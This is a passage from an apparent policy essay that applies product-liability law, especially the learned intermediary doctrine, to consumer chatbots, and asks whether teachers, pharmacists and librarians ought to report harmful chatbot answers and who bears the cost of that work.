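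A teacher could be in a worse position than those pilots, because she has no control over the chatbot. Suppose a school's software emails her at 11 p.m. about a pupil's conversation with it, and by the time she reads the email the next morning, the pupil has hurt himself. Her late reply would be easy to document, but it might take a lawsuit to find out why the chatbot answered as it did. A legal duty to report would add to this risk, because a professional who failed to recognise a chatbot's role might then have broken the law.

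### Why the learned intermediary doctrine fits poorly

American law normally requires a company to warn users about its product's dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states accept, the maker of a prescription drug can meet that duty by giving an adequate warning to the prescriber. If a patient has a side effect that the company described to the doctor, the patient will usually lose a claim that the company failed to warn him.

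The doctrine assumes that the doctor reads the drug's warning, knows the patient's history, decides whether the benefits justify the risks and explains both in terms the patient can understand. The patient can't lawfully get the drug without a prescriber.

Nobody prescribes ChatGPT, so the man with the sore back didn't need his pharmacist's permission to ask it about painkillers. She learned of the conversation only after he had been in hospital. The developer had not sent her a list of ChatGPT's known faults, so she would have had no warning to pass on even if she had known he was using it.

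Drug makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning doctors, but courts have made exceptions. In 1968, a federal appeals court held that a polio vaccine's maker had to see that warnings reached the public, because people were receiving the vaccine at mass clinics where no doctor weighed each person's risks. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court declined to give the rule's full protection to a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women. Makers of nonprescription medicines generally have to warn the buyer. A general-purpose chatbot is much more like these products than like an ordinary prescription drug, because companies promote it to the public and people use it on their own.

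The doctrine might fit better if a psychiatrist chose a particular therapy app for a patient after reading its maker's warnings. Even then, the maker could later change the app, so a single warning at the start might not be enough.

### How reporting can add to a developer's duties

Supporters of reporting can accept most of these objections. A pharmacist who reports a bad answer doesn't become responsible for preventing it, any more than a doctor who submits a Yellow Card becomes responsible for the safety of the drug. Her report may even make it harder for the developer to avoid that responsibility, because the developer then has to explain what it did with the information.

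This reply depends on how a legislature writes the rules. The legislature could specify that a developer cannot use the existence of a reporting scheme as a defence, and that a professional is not liable for failing to recognise or report a chatbot's part in a harm. Professionals' existing duties, such as reporting child abuse, would not change. Developers would still have to test and monitor their products and warn users directly.

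The objection about unpaid work is stronger. A scheme that relies on librarians working through their lunch breaks shifts some of the work of finding faults from companies to public services, whoever is legally liable. Supporters can answer this objection only by paying for the time. Librarians already do much of this work unpaid, because they have to search for articles that AI has invented whether or not anyone wants a report of what they find.
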